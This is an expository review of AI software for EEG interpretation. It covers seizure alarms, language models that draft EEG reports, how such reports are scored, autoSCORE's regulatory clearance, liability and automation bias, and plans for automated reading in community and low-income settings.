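Whether a false alarm or a missed case is worse depends on the treatment that follows an alarm. If doctors had treated every patient for whom Clarity raised an alarm in the 604 recordings, they would have treated 36 people needlessly for every seven with status epilepticus. This would do more good than harm only if leaving one case untreated were at least five times as harmful as treating one person needlessly. That could be true of a single dose of a benzodiazepine in a patient whom doctors already strongly suspected of having a seizure. It is unlikely to be true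 of an anaesthetic coma, and Luo and colleagues advise confirming the seizure on EEG before inducing one. Patients with obvious convulsions need treatment at once, whatever the software shows.

If the alarm only summons an expert, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Alsherbini and colleagues simulated this by having each expert judge only the 43 recordings, out of 604, that Clarity had flagged. The experts' sensitivity stayed the same and their specificity improved. A remote reader could cover many hospitals this way, provided that someone answers quickly at night. Doctors would still have to request a full EEG when they strongly suspect a seizure and the headband shows none. In a hospital with nobody to call, the staff would have to either treat on the alarm alone or transfer the patient. Most of the patients who set off an alarm in Alsherbini and colleagues' sample would then have been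 treated or transferred for a seizure that the experts did not see.

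## Language models that write EEG reports

The doctor who orders an EEG usually acts on the written report and may never look at the traces. A whole-recording classifier such as SCORE-AI can label an EEG "focal epileptiform", but a report also describes the background activity, sleep and any technical problems, interprets doubtful findings and answers the question that prompted the test. For a patient who has fainted twice, the report might state that the sharp waves over the left temporal region appeared only in drowsiness, looked like wicket spikes and do not support a diagnosis of epilepsy.

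Several groups have built language models that write EEG reports. These reports can closely resemble those written by humans, but that is a poor guide to whether they are correct. Nobody appears to have tested how any of these systems affects patient care, or tested them with EEG readers who lack specialist training.

General-purpose models did badly when researchers gave them the raw EEG signal. *EEGProbe* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 620 questions, with the EEGs supplied mostly as lists of numbers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 42%. Seven of the 11 were right exactly half the time when asked whether a sample contained a seizure, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32 of 50 right on that task, and coin tosses would do at least as well about once in 30 attempts. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, which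 may have lowered the scores. Even so, the results help explain why developers of report-writing systems add a component to process the EEG first.

### CELM: from recording to text

*Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun, 2026) describes CELM, a system that learns from examples to write reports from EEG recordings. The researchers used 9,922 reports and about 11,000 hours of EEG from two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, and tested the system on patients whose EEGs were not used in training.

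Length is the main obstacle. A two-hour EEG with 22 channels and 200 measurements a second contains about 31.7 million numbers, far more than a language model can take in at once. CELM shortens the recording and then writes the report in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a network already trained on large amounts of EEG, converts each second of each channel into a list of numbers that summarises it.
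2. CELM pools the 220 lists from every ten seconds of EEG into one, so two hours become 720 lists.
3. A small connecting network adds information about their order and converts each list into the form that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model, Qwen3-4B, receives the converted lists, the patient's history if there is one, and an instruction naming the sections to write. It produces the report one word at a time.

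The developers trained only the connecting network. Training minimised

*L* = −Σ ln *P*(*y*ₜ | EEG, instruction, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the *t*-th word, or part of a word, in the human report. The loss is low when the system gives a high probability to each word that the human wrote. Every word has the same weight, so the "no" in "no epileptiform discharges" matters no more than any other word. Pooling is another possible weakness, because a discharge that lasts a tenth of a second may affect only a few of the 220 lists. CELM does have trouble with discharges, though their rarity in the training data could also explain that.

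The main results use ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated report shares with the human-written one. CELM scored 0.56 at Massachusetts General and 0.64 at Brigham and Women's, while the best competing program scored about 0.3 at each. Most of the competing programs were not trained on these hospitals' reports, so part of CELM's lead may come from matching their writing style.

To check for this, Pradeepkumar and colleagues gave CELM another patient's EEG. Its ROUGE-1 score at Brigham and Women's fell from 0.64 to 0.39, and they conclude that CELM relies on the recording. The spread of the scores suggests another explanation. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, averaged 0.54 in this test with a standard deviation of 0.44. The spread could be that wide only if many reports scored close to zero, as a missing report would. The figures are consistent with about 40% of reports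 scoring zero and the rest about 0.9. If the same 40% also scored zero on ROUGE-1, the others averaged 0.64, about the same as with the right EEG. In that case, the wrong recording made CELM fail more often, but the reports it did produce resembled the human ones as closely as before. The individual scores would show whether this happened.

CELM also did much worse at a new hospital. When the developers trained it at Brigham and Women's and tested it at Massachusetts General, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.36. BERTScore fell only from 0.87 to 0.80, from which the developers infer that much of the meaning was preserved. But Qwen3-4B also scored 0.80 at Massachusetts General when given the patient's history and no EEG.

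Checks by people were more encouraging. The researchers compared 30 reports with the originals by hand and found that CELM was better than its competitors at recognising abnormal recordings and naming the affected side, so it probably does extract some information from the EEG. It still often called mildly abnormal recordings normal, sometimes after describing the abnormality correctly. Six clinicians and biomedical engineering researchers also ranked CELM's report first in 98 of 120 comparisons with two other programs, but both programs were weak, and the reviewers judged the reports against the original report without seeing the EEG.

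### ERIA: a language model with tools

*ERIA* (Sameh, Kuruppu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that calls specialist programs and reads their results rather than the EEG itself. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion parameters and runs on the hospital's own computer, so patients' data need not leave the building.

Some of these tools calculate signal quality, frequencies or the similarity between the two sides of the head. Others are trained networks that classify the background as normal or abnormal, estimate whether the patient is asleep or look for seizure-like activity. SpikeNet2 searches for discharges. The language model chooses a tool and a stretch of EEG, reads the output and decides what to examine next. It makes about 47 tool calls per recording, then writes a report with sections on the background, sleep, discharges, seizures and overall impression.

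A reader can trace a statement in the report back to a tool's output, which CELM does not allow. Developers can also replace one tool without retraining the rest. But the language model receives only the tools' probabilities, so if SpikeNet2 marks a wicket spike, the model can check whether the patient was drowsy but cannot examine the wave's shape. Some of the tools are also fairly inaccurate. In the developers' own tests, the background tool was right for 84% of recordings, and a tool that screens ten-second samples for slowing and seizures was right for 68%.

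Sameh and colleagues improved only the written instructions that tell the model how to investigate an EEG. They used 200 routine EEGs with reports by board-certified epileptologists: 50 to revise the instructions, 50 to choose the best version and 100 for the final test. In each round, ERIA wrote reports on three EEGs, and a second language model graded them against the epileptologists' reports. A third model read the grades and the record of ERIA's work, then proposed new instructions. The system kept a proposal for further testing only if it raised the score.

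On the 100 test recordings, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.60 out of 1. The new instructions raised the share of cases in which ERIA checked for sleep in the early, middle and late parts of the recording from 40% to 98%, which should help it avoid calling the slow waves of normal sleep abnormal. But one new instruction was to look for sleep spindles and other waves that none of ERIA's tools was designed to detect, which could lead it to make up findings.

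ERIA also scored 86.9 on the general analysis tasks in *BrainBench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), slightly above the previous best of 85.0. Those tasks include filtering signals and measuring frequencies, so the score reflects ERIA's tools more than its clinical judgement. Nobody has compared ERIA and CELM on the same recordings.

### Pictures and ten-second samples

CerebraGloss (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works from pictures of the traces, which is closer to how people read an EEG. The team trained it on text they generated automatically with the help of a program that detects waveforms. It can describe a wave and answer follow-up questions. On a test of 90 ten-second samples, it answered 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly. ERIA answered 71% correctly, but it could not use several of its tools on such short samples.

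*NeuroNarrator* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes ten-second samples, using both the signal and a map of its strength across the scalp. The researchers trained it on about 160,000 samples, with descriptions that GPT-4.1 wrote from measurements and dataset labels. Ordinary software can therefore directly calculate much of what NeuroNarrator learned to write, such as which frequency band is strongest.

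GPT-4.1 also graded the results. Human experts scored 1,500 of the descriptions, and the distribution of their scores was similar to GPT-4.1's. This similarity doesn't show that they agreed on individual descriptions, because two graders can give the same number of high marks to different ones.

### How to score a report

Word overlap is cheap to calculate, but it can reward a report that misses the one finding that matters. Here is an invented example:

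| Report | Text | Share of the human report's words |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Posterior dominant rhythm of 9 Hz, symmetric and reactive to eye opening. Normal drowsiness and sleep. Rare left temporal sharp waves in sleep. | |
| Program A | Posterior dominant rhythm of 9 Hz, symmetric and reactive to eye opening. Normal drowsiness and sleep. No sharp waves in sleep. | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Program B | Occasional epileptiform discharges over the left temporal lobe while asleep. Otherwise unremarkable. | 2 of 23 (9%) |

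Program A misses the only abnormality and scores 87%. Program B finds it and scores 9%.

Real EEG reports are so repetitive that even a randomly chosen description can share most of its words with the correct one. *Explainable Interictal Epileptiform Discharge Detection Method Based on Scalp EEG* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds a similar EEG sample in its records and copies that sample's description word for word. On samples from 11 children in Wuhan, the program scored 92 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the correct description. A description picked at random from samples with the same label ("discharge" or "no discharge") scored 83, and one picked at random from all the samples scored 60. On a public dataset, where the researchers had produced the descriptions from templates, the program scored 75 and the random choice with the same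 label scored 74.

Sameh and colleagues used a better method for ERIA. Their grading model compares findings instead of words, in seven areas, and gives each area a score *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The total is a weighted average over the areas that the human report covers:

*S* = Σ *ws* / Σ *w*

The weight *w* is 0.25 for the background, 0.20 for seizures and 0.15 for epileptiform discharges. Sleep, focal abnormalities, the overall classification and the impression each have a weight of 0.10.

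Reports with serious mistakes can still get substantial credit under this score. If a report misses focal discharges that were the only abnormality in the recording, it gets no credit for discharges, focal abnormalities, classification or impression, but it can still score 0.55 for the rest. A report that describes focal discharges in a normal EEG can score the same. ERIA's average of 0.60 is therefore only slightly above the score of an otherwise perfect report with an error that could lead to a false diagnosis of epilepsy. The average does not show how often ERIA makes that error, and a separate count of invented and missed discharges would be much more useful.

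The grades a language model gives can also change over time. CerebraGloss's conversational answers originally scored 4.76, but the same answers scored 4.13 when Sameh and colleagues regraded them with the current version of the same procedure. That drop is more than twice ERIA's improvement on that test with the new instructions, from 3.60 to 3.87.

Developers can check a scoring method against experts' grades. *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)* (2026) describes such a check for reports on seizure videos. Three epileptologists graded 60 reports, and a quality index designed for the task matched their grades more closely than the other measures did.

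### What large pretrained models add

CELM's encoder is one of several large networks trained on many EEGs in the hope of learning features useful for any task. *NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) tested such networks on 42 datasets with about 260,000 hours of EEG, fitting a simple linear classifier to each pretrained model's output without changing the model itself. The EEG models did not consistently beat general time-series models trained on other kinds of data. In seizure detection, most of the pretrained models scored close to a network with random weights. Only NeuroLM and REVE did clearly better, and CELM uses neither.

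*EEG-Bench*, a comparison on 14 datasets, similarly found that simpler models often remained competitive, particularly when the clinical data differed from the training data.

These results weaken the case for expecting good reports from a system merely because it contains a large pretrained EEG model. CELM's encoder may still be useful, because a simple classifier may fail to extract information that a more complex one could use. In the NeuroAtlas sleep tests, a small network that tracked changes over time closed most of the gap to the best specialised programs.

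Standard accuracy measures were also a poor guide to clinical usefulness. When Kontras and colleagues ranked models by the share of seizures detected at given false-alarm rates, instead of by the area under the ROC curve, the order changed on every dataset. In sleep recordings, a model's sleep stages could closely match the experts' while its estimate of how long the patient took to reach REM sleep, which doctors use in diagnosis, was still wrong. Kontras and colleagues argue that the real test of a model is whether patients do better when doctors use it.

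### Who could check the draft

No report-writing system described here appears to have undergone that test. Pradeepkumar and colleagues present CELM as a research tool whose drafts a neurologist must review, and they note that clinical use would require regulatory approval. Sameh and colleagues tested ERIA on old recordings from one collection and did not have EEG specialists review its reports.

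A reviewer has to read the whole EEG, not just the marked waves, to confirm a draft's statement that there are "no epileptiform discharges". The draft therefore saves a specialist little more than some typing, and a neurologist without specialist training may not notice a mistake. ERIA's record of its tool calls gives the times of the discharges it reports, so a reviewer can check them, but it doesn't help with discharges that its tools missed. For now, the most defensible use is probably drafting the routine description of the background for a specialist who has read the recording.

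## What regulators have cleared autoSCORE to do

Report-writing systems are still research tools, but hospitals in the United States and Europe can buy autoSCORE, the commercial form of SCORE-AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it twice, each time as an aid to a qualified person who also reads the EEG. But the case for using it is strongest in places where no such person is available.

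### Clearance by comparison

Most medium-risk medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device has the same intended use as one already on the market, called a predicate, and is as safe and effective. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the differences raise no new safety concerns. A device that meets these requirements is cleared. Approval is a stricter process for high-risk devices, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

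For the first clearance, on 7 January 2024, Holberg EEG chose two programs that mark epileptiform discharges, encevis and Persyst 13. The company's summary, published by FDA, describes five tests. Three compared autoSCORE with human experts, and two compared it with the older programs. The results against encevis were as follows:

| Test | autoSCORE | encevis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 routine EEGs: recordings with discharges that the program flagged | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
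| The same 100 EEGs: recordings without discharges that it cleared | 61 of 70 | 19 of 70 |
| 58 routine EEGs: marks that matched the experts' | 198 of 509 (39%) | 208 of 805 (26%) |

AutoSCORE was clearly more selective, although the first two rows count a single mark from encevis as a positive result for the whole recording.

The older programs had no equivalent of autoSCORE's most distinctive feature, its overall verdict on a recording, so Holberg EEG tested the verdict against experts' readings. FDA accepted that the verdict did not change the intended use. That is reasonable if a doctor reads every EEG. But a hospital could use a "normal" verdict, unlike a list of marks, to decide that nobody needs to read the recording.

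The first clearance covered patients over three months old whose EEGs were recorded in a hospital or EEG laboratory, but not in intensive care. The summary includes a warning that Holberg EEG had not validated the program for home recordings.

### Version 2.0

On 9 April 2025, the FDA cleared version 2.0 (K243743) for long-term monitoring and for ambulatory EEGs, which are recorded while patients go about their normal activities. For recordings longer than four hours, the program reports how many segments of two to four hours contain each type of abnormality. Patients must be at least two years old for these longer recordings. The predicate devices were encevis and autoSCORE's previous version.

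Holberg EEG judged autoSCORE's marks by their positive predictive value. In its summary for FDA, the company explains that false positives are generally considered worse than false negatives, and cites Benbadis's work on over-reading. This priority is sensible when the user examines the whole EEG, but wrong for a program used to decide which EEGs go unread, because nobody would then find the abnormalities it missed. In the test of 80 long recordings, autoSCORE classified 15 as normal, and the experts considered five of those abnormal. The proportion is high partly because 85% of the recordings were abnormal.

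The program attaches a probability to each mark. A copy of the summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics includes a table of how often the experts accepted marks at each level:

| Probability given by autoSCORE | Marks checked | Accepted by at least two of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 42 | 36% |
| 50% to 60% | 287 | 44% |
| 60% to 70% | 346 | 51% |
| 70% to 80% | 569 | 64% |
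| 80% to 90% | 701 | 72% |
| 90% to 100% | 761 | 83% |

The marks to which autoSCORE gives higher probabilities are correct more often, but the probabilities are too high. Holberg EEG required only that the marks be ranked correctly, which a program could do even if it overstated every probability. A specialist can judge the wave directly, but a less certain reader may take "85%" to mean that the mark has an 85% chance of being correct.

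The summary concludes that major harm is unlikely because medical professionals review the results, and that an error may lead to "minor injury". But a false diagnosis of epilepsy is more than a minor injury. The conclusion also depends on reviewers catching the program's mistakes, and neither summary reports a test of this because every test measured the program by itself.

### Europe and Australia

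AutoSCORE also has a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. It had the mark by September 2025, when Natus announced its purchase of Holberg EEG. Natus announced the global launch in March 2026 (Natus, 2026) and in July added the program to BRAIN QUICK, an EEG platform widely used in Europe (Natus, 2026). The launch announcement does not include the European wording of the intended use or describe any testing for the CE mark, so the American summaries are the better source of evidence.

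Shahrizaila and Brinkmann (2026) explain in *From promise to practice* that the EU's AI Act will class most medical AI as high-risk, which will add requirements to keep monitoring systems after sale and to disclose the systems' limitations to users. They give August 2027 as the deadline for full compliance. Monitoring could provide the evidence on everyday use that the clearance tests lack, if someone checks the EEGs the program marks as normal as well as those it flags.

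It is unclear whether Australia has approved autoSCORE. Natus's launch announcement does not mention Australia, and its product page says autoSCORE is not available in every country. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, can shorten its own assessment by relying on evidence of authorisation overseas, according to its *Use of market authorisation evidence from comparable overseas regulators for medical devices* (2026). However, the device still needs its own entry in the national register.

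### Who counts as a qualified reader

The American label describes autoSCORE as an aid to neurologists, for use by "qualified medical practitioners who will exercise professional judgment". The summary for version 2.0 describes the intended user as a suitably trained professional qualified to review EEGs. RegDataLab's *510(k) K243743* gives FDA's definition of the whole product category, which requires a qualified user to verify all output.

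A general neurologist in the United States almost certainly qualifies under this wording. The label does not mention a fellowship, a certificate or a minimum number of EEGs, so the decision about who is qualified falls to the profession, which has not set a minimum standard. A general practitioner or nurse in a region without neurologists would have a much weaker claim to be the intended user.

*Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* nevertheless presents SCORE-AI as a way to widen access to EEG interpretation worldwide, particularly in countries short of trained readers. *Rewiring the brain* is more cautious, presenting supervised decision support as the best case for early use. According to Shahrizaila and Brinkmann, the IFCN also wants AI to support neurophysiologists' judgement, not replace it.

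FDA has no authority over how doctors in other countries use autoSCORE, but the label's wording shows which use Holberg EEG offered evidence for. A country that wanted to use the program without a qualified reader would need its own evidence for that use, and good results with specialists would not be enough.

### Who answers for an error

Shahrizaila and Brinkmann write that doctors remain accountable for their medical decisions whether or not they use AI, but that malpractice law has not kept up with the technology. They say that when nobody can explain a program's output, it is hard for a court to decide whether it was reasonable to accept or reject that output, and whether a mistake was a defect or within the program's normal range of error.

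AutoSCORE's published results make the second question somewhat easier to answer. In the version 2.0 test, the experts rejected 44% of the program's marks for focal discharges. A single false mark is therefore normal, and a doctor who treated it as proof of epilepsy could not easily blame the company. A claim against the manufacturer would be more plausible if the program missed far more abnormal EEGs at one hospital than the published figures suggest, though poor recordings might also explain the difference.

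The label helps protect the manufacturer from blame because it requires the user to review the EEG and reach an independent conclusion. A neurologist who signed a report based only on a green "normal" indicator would have ignored that instruction. The hospital might share the blame if it gave neurologists too little time to read every EEG.

Liability could also affect how doctors read EEGs. If a neurologist overrules a warning that turns out to be right, the warning is on record, but if they accept a false one, the error may never be discovered, because a later normal EEG does not disprove epilepsy. This gives a cautious doctor a reason to accept doubtful discharges, which would make over-reading worse.

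Responsibility is even harder to assign when no clinician is involved. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann see a possible use for fully autonomous software where there are no experts, but warn that it is unclear who would be legally responsible for a wrong diagnosis. A health ministry that introduced such a system could settle much of this beforehand by accepting responsibility and agreeing with the supplier on who would compensate patients.

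### Whether readers overrule the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. The best-known warning for EEG comes from electrocardiography, where automated readings have been routine for decades. *The future of EEG education in the era of artificial intelligence* (McLaren, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that inexperienced readers of electrocardiograms may lack the confidence to overrule the software. EEG readers could well behave in the same way, but neither McLaren and colleagues nor Shahrizaila and Brinkmann give figures for EEG.

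A trial of nerve and muscle tests shows why the software's accuracy alone is not enough. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann list the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 200 patients to interpretation by a physician alone or by a physician with an AI system and found no difference. The hybrid EEG study by Kural and colleagues was more encouraging, but its readers were experienced specialists who rejected most of the false marks.

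Deferring to the program is not always harmful. In the test on 60 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, the majority of the experts wrongly reported discharges in 27% of the people without epilepsy, compared with 10% for SCORE-AI. A reader as prone to false positives as those experts would have done better on these recordings by copying the program every time. But this argument treats the program as better than the reader, which contradicts the safety case in the FDA summaries, where the reader is meant to catch the program's errors.

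The worst combination would be a reader who accepts every discharge the program reports and adds others. If the reader's errors and the program's were unrelated, the share of people with a false report would rise from 27% to 34%, because only 73% × 90% = 66% would have no false report from either. Doctors who fear missing epilepsy might easily do this. A hospital should therefore decide in advance what happens when the reader and the program disagree.

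Whether readers see the program's result before or after the EEG probably matters too. Natus' *autoSCORE™ AI-powered EEG Analysis* advertises a coloured summary of each study that users can see before they open it. Readers who already know that the program considers an EEG abnormal may look too hard for an abnormality, much as in the history bias described earlier. Hiding the result until readers have recorded an opinion would reduce this problem and let the hospital track how often they change their minds after seeing it, and in which direction. Staff could then no longer use the summary to plan their day, but a coordinator who does not read the EEGs could do that for them.

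### Learning to read alongside software

McLaren and colleagues argue that neurologists must still learn EEG. They expect AI to work best when well-trained people supervise it, and they want every trainee to learn what the programs can do, where they fail and how to explain the results to patients. Neurologists who have finished training would need courses too. Two of the five writers have links to the technology. Beniczky worked on SCORE-AI, and Westover co-founded the EEG company Beacon Biosignals.

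One of their suggestions is that trainees spend less time scrolling through recordings that last several days and more time on the excerpts that AI has flagged. This would remove a lot of tedious work, but trainees would also see much less normal EEG, which they need in order to recognise harmless background fluctuations. They could safely skip part of a three-day recording if they still read plenty of complete routine EEGs.

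Shahrizaila and Brinkmann distinguish deskilling, in which trainees never learn to read an EEG because software does it for them, from "mis-skilling", in which they learn the software's mistakes as facts. Mis-skilling is a considerable risk with autoSCORE. The experts accepted only 56% of its marks for focal discharges and 45% of those for generalised discharges, so a trainee who assumed the marks were correct would be misled about half the time.

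Software could still improve on the present teaching. A trainee could read the whole EEG and record an answer before seeing the program's result, and a specialist could then review the cases where the two differed. That would direct scarce teaching time to the most instructive recordings. Starting from the program's marks would probably make the teaching worse, because the trainee would never practise finding a discharge. No trial has compared the two approaches, but residencies could run one cheaply by teaching one group each way and testing both on recordings without software.

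Poorly trained readers would eventually make the software worse too. McLaren and colleagues point out that programs learn from human readings, so better EEG teaching should also produce better AI. If the next generation of readers mostly confirmed what a program had marked, developers who used their reports as labels would train new programs on the old program's errors.

### The British proposal for community EEGs

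*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*, by John Terry and Rohit Shankar, proposes using software for more than helping a reader. First EEGs would move out of hospitals, and software would prescreen them so that trained experts could concentrate on selected cases. Staff with little training would record the EEGs with easily fitted headsets. One system designed for remote areas, BrainCapture's BC-1, takes as little as 30 minutes to learn.

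More than half of people with suspected epilepsy in the UK wait over six weeks for an EEG, and waits of more than eight months are not uncommon, although the national quality standard recommends a recording within 72 hours of the event if possible. These waits are for the test itself, so software will shorten them only where the delay comes from reading EEGs rather than recording them. The headsets may therefore do more than the AI to reduce waits.

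Terry and Shankar acknowledge that there is little evidence on accuracy or cost in community settings and that non-specialists could misinterpret the recordings. They call for a national research programme, quality checks and clear referral routes. They also recommend BioEP, a program that estimates how strongly an apparently normal EEG supports a diagnosis of epilepsy, for ranking patients whose community EEGs are inconclusive. Terry is managing director of Neuronostics, which sells BioEP.

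The proposal does not specify what would happen to an EEG that the software classifies as normal. The risk would be small if a specialist still read it later. Abbott Northwestern Hospital in Minneapolis, the first American hospital to use autoSCORE, works in roughly this way. In *How a major Twin Cities healthcare provider is pioneering the use of AI*, a promotional account from Natus that gives no figures, the neurologist Ram Mohan Sankaraneni reports that the program's ranking lets him read the most urgent recordings first. Changing the order of reading is consistent with the label, but leaving the "normal" EEGs unread would not be.

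### How many abnormal EEGs triage would miss

Two different figures could describe the risk of leaving EEGs unread. One is the share of abnormal EEGs that the program wrongly clears. The other is the share of cleared EEGs that are in fact abnormal. The second looks better when few of the patients have an abnormal EEG, even if the program is no better at finding abnormalities. The table applies autoSCORE's results on 4,850 EEGs from one hospital (sensitivity 83.1%, specificity 91.8%) to 1,000 recordings:

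| Share of EEGs that are abnormal | EEGs cleared | Abnormal EEGs among them | Share of cleared EEGs that are abnormal | Share of abnormal EEGs wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36%, as at that hospital | 651 | 60 | 9% | 17% |
| 15% | 806 | 25 | 3% | 17% |
| 5% | 881 | 8 | 1% | 17% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99% of the EEGs the program cleared in the last row were normal, even though it missed one in six abnormal EEGs. Among patients under 22, it missed more than one in four.

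The time saved would be modest. Kural's experts took an average of 160 seconds to search a 20-minute EEG for discharges, so leaving 651 EEGs unread would save 29 hours of expert time, or about half an hour for each abnormal EEG missed. A full reading with a report takes longer, so the real saving would be greater, but probably not enough to justify missing so many abnormal EEGs.

The 17% may be too pessimistic. Each of the 4,850 EEGs had only one expert reader, who may have called some normal recordings abnormal, and many of the missed abnormalities may have been mild slowing with little effect on treatment. When 11 experts voted on 100 EEGs, autoSCORE missed none of the 57 abnormal ones. The summary's confidence interval for that result, 100% to 100%, is misleading. Holberg EEG calculated it by repeatedly drawing new samples from the 57 results, and since all were correct, no sample could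 contain an error. The true miss rate could be as high as 6% by a standard exact calculation.

Neither figure comes from community EEGs, which may be noisier and include more healthy people. A convincing study would record consecutive patients with the headset the service planned to use. At least two experts would read every EEG without seeing the program's result, including those it marked as normal, because otherwise its misses would go undetected. The researchers should report misses separately for discharges, focal slowing and mild diffuse slowing, and break out the results for children.

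The study would also have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that the program wrongly clears fewer than 2% of abnormal EEGs, researchers would need about 150 abnormal recordings if it missed none, or about 530 if it missed five. If 15% of community EEGs were abnormal, they would have to record between 1,000 and 3,500 patients. This is feasible for a national health service. After the launch, experts could keep reading a random sample of cleared EEGs to detect any decline in accuracy.

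A normal EEG does not rule out epilepsy, so even a program that never missed an abnormal EEG could not be used to decide who needs to see a specialist. A community service would have to refer patients based on their history, whatever the software's result.

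## EEG reading where there are almost no neurologists

In much of sub-Saharan Africa, a patient whose EEG result is in doubt has no neurologist to see, whereas a patient in Britain can eventually see one. *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*, which Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues published in September 2026, reports an average of 0.6 neurologists per million people in the region and none in ten African countries. Its sources date from 2016 and 2022, so the number of neurologists may have risen a little since.

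Low-income countries have up to 82 times fewer neurologists per head than high-income ones, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) report described in the World Federation of Neurology's *Global Status Report on Neurology* (2025). Only 102 of WHO's 194 member states supplied data (UN News, 2025), and the states that did not may well be worse off.

Most people with epilepsy in poor countries also go without treatment. According to a pooled estimate from 2022, 71% of people with active epilepsy in low- and middle-income countries do not receive appropriate treatment, and local figures range from about 50% to nearly 100%. Software that reads EEGs probably would not get many more people with convulsions treated, though the case for it is stronger for people whose seizures are harder to recognise.

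### Few machines and high prices

*Validation of a smartphone-based EEG among people with epilepsy* (McKenzie, Lim and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of doctors and other informants in 37 countries that put the availability of EEG at 63% in low-income countries and 71% in lower-middle-income ones. Only 40% of doctors in the low-income countries considered the test affordable. According to Ryvlin and colleagues, the same survey found that only the richest 10% to 20% of people in low-income countries could pay for such tests.

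Even where EEG is available, it can be out of reach for many patients. In 2013, Cameroon's 20 million people had about a dozen EEG machines, all in Yaoundé and Douala, according to *Anomalies de l'électro-encéphalogramme en neurologie pédiatrique*. Sen, Newton and Ngwende (2025), in *Epilepsy in low- to middle-income countries*, put the price of a routine EEG at $50 to $100 and note that most patients travel hundreds of kilometres to have one. In Kilifi, a mostly rural part of the Kenyan coast, average income was about $8 a month when Mbuba, Ngugi and colleagues (2012) studied epilepsy treatment there, so even a $50 EEG would cost about six months' income.

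Some existing EEG machines stand idle. McKenzie and colleagues mention a Nigerian study in which EEG services ran at a quarter of their capacity because of strikes, rising prices and shortages of recording paper and electrode gel, none of which automated reading would have fixed.

### The proposal

Ryvlin and colleagues suggest combining cheap mobile EEG equipment with SCORE-AI. A local health worker would record the EEG and upload it, SCORE-AI would classify it on a remote server, and primary care staff would use the result to decide on treatment or referral. This is a form of task-sharing, in which people with limited training do work that specialists normally do.

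The proposal doesn't make clear who would check the program's answer. A diagram in the review calls the process "semiautomated", but the text argues that fully automated reading at expert level is already achievable. These clinics have nobody to do the checking that autoSCORE's American label requires.

Two of the nine authors, Harald Aurlien and Jesper Tveit, work for Natus, which sells autoSCORE. The article lists their jobs but declares no conflicts of interest. It still discusses the obstacles fairly openly, including unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and uncertainty about who is responsible for mistakes. Ryvlin and colleagues call for trials in poor countries and for testing on local data. The SCORE-AI tests they cite all come from the European and North American studies described earlier.

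### Cheap EEG in Bhutan, Guinea and Kenya

Three field studies suggest how the recording half of the plan might work. McKenzie and colleagues compared a tablet-based EEG with a standard one in Bhutan, which had few neurologists and no routine EEG service. Sokolov, Bachir and colleagues (2020) tried a modified version of the tablet system in Guinea, in *Tablet‐based electroencephalography diagnostics for patients with epilepsy*. *Feasibility of a Smartphone-based EEG Recording System for Neurological Evaluation in Kenya*, a conference abstract by Enkhtsetseg, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, reports the largest of the three studies.

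| | Bhutan, 2014–2015 | Guinea, 2018–2019 | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 205 people | 149 people, two EEGs each | 2,162 EEGs in 20 hospitals |
| Equipment | Tablet and 14-electrode cap, about $300 | Similar, with extra electrodes over the temporal lobes | BrainCapture BC-1, 27 leads |
| Who made the recordings | Staff with less than an hour's training | Staff with an hour's training | Trained health workers |
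| Who read them | Neurologists | Specialists in North America and Britain | Clinical neurophysiologists |
| Lost or unusable | 52 people lacked one of the two EEGs, and 11 recordings were too short | 25 people had no usable EEG after two attempts | 86 recordings (4%) |
| EEGs with discharges | 14%, against 25% on standard EEG | 30% on the first, 17% on the second | 22% |

The Bhutanese study is the only one of the three that compared its cheap device with a standard EEG. The device picked up discharges in only 20 of the 51 people who had them on the standard recording, and readers reported discharges in 8 of the 154 who did not. It was much worse at detecting focal discharges (13 of 42) than generalised ones (7 of 9), probably in part because the cap had no electrodes over the temporal lobes.

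The device did not cause all of the disagreement. Staff made the two recordings one after the other, and discharges come and go, so two standard EEGs would also have disagreed some of the time. In Guinea, 12 of the 23 people with discharges on their first EEG had none on the second, made with the same equipment. Many of them, though, had started antiseizure drugs in the months between, which may have suppressed the discharges.

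In Guinea's heat, sweat and muscle activity spoiled many recordings, and at least one channel was faulty or full of artefacts in 48% of the first EEGs and 58% of the second. Of the 149 people, 25 (17%) had no usable EEG. Sokolov and colleagues report this share as 8.3%, which is roughly 25 divided by the total number of recordings.

In Kenya, 96% of recordings were good enough to interpret, a far more encouraging result. *Feasibility and diagnostic added value of a point of care mobile EEG* explains that the BC-1's phone app monitors the electrodes and warns the user at once if one comes loose, which may partly account for the difference. The staff in Bhutan had no such warning. But Enkhtsetseg and colleagues had no standard EEG for comparison and did not report patient outcomes. Three of them work for BrainCapture, and two members of the Guinea team held shares in the company.

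People read the EEGs in all three studies. The studies therefore show that health workers can make readable recordings, but they show little about how SCORE-AI, which was trained mainly on hospital recordings from Scandinavia, would perform on recordings affected by sweat, loose electrodes or sparse caps. A specialist can declare a recording unreadable, but someone would have to test whether SCORE-AI flags the same recordings or reports sharp-looking artefacts as discharges.

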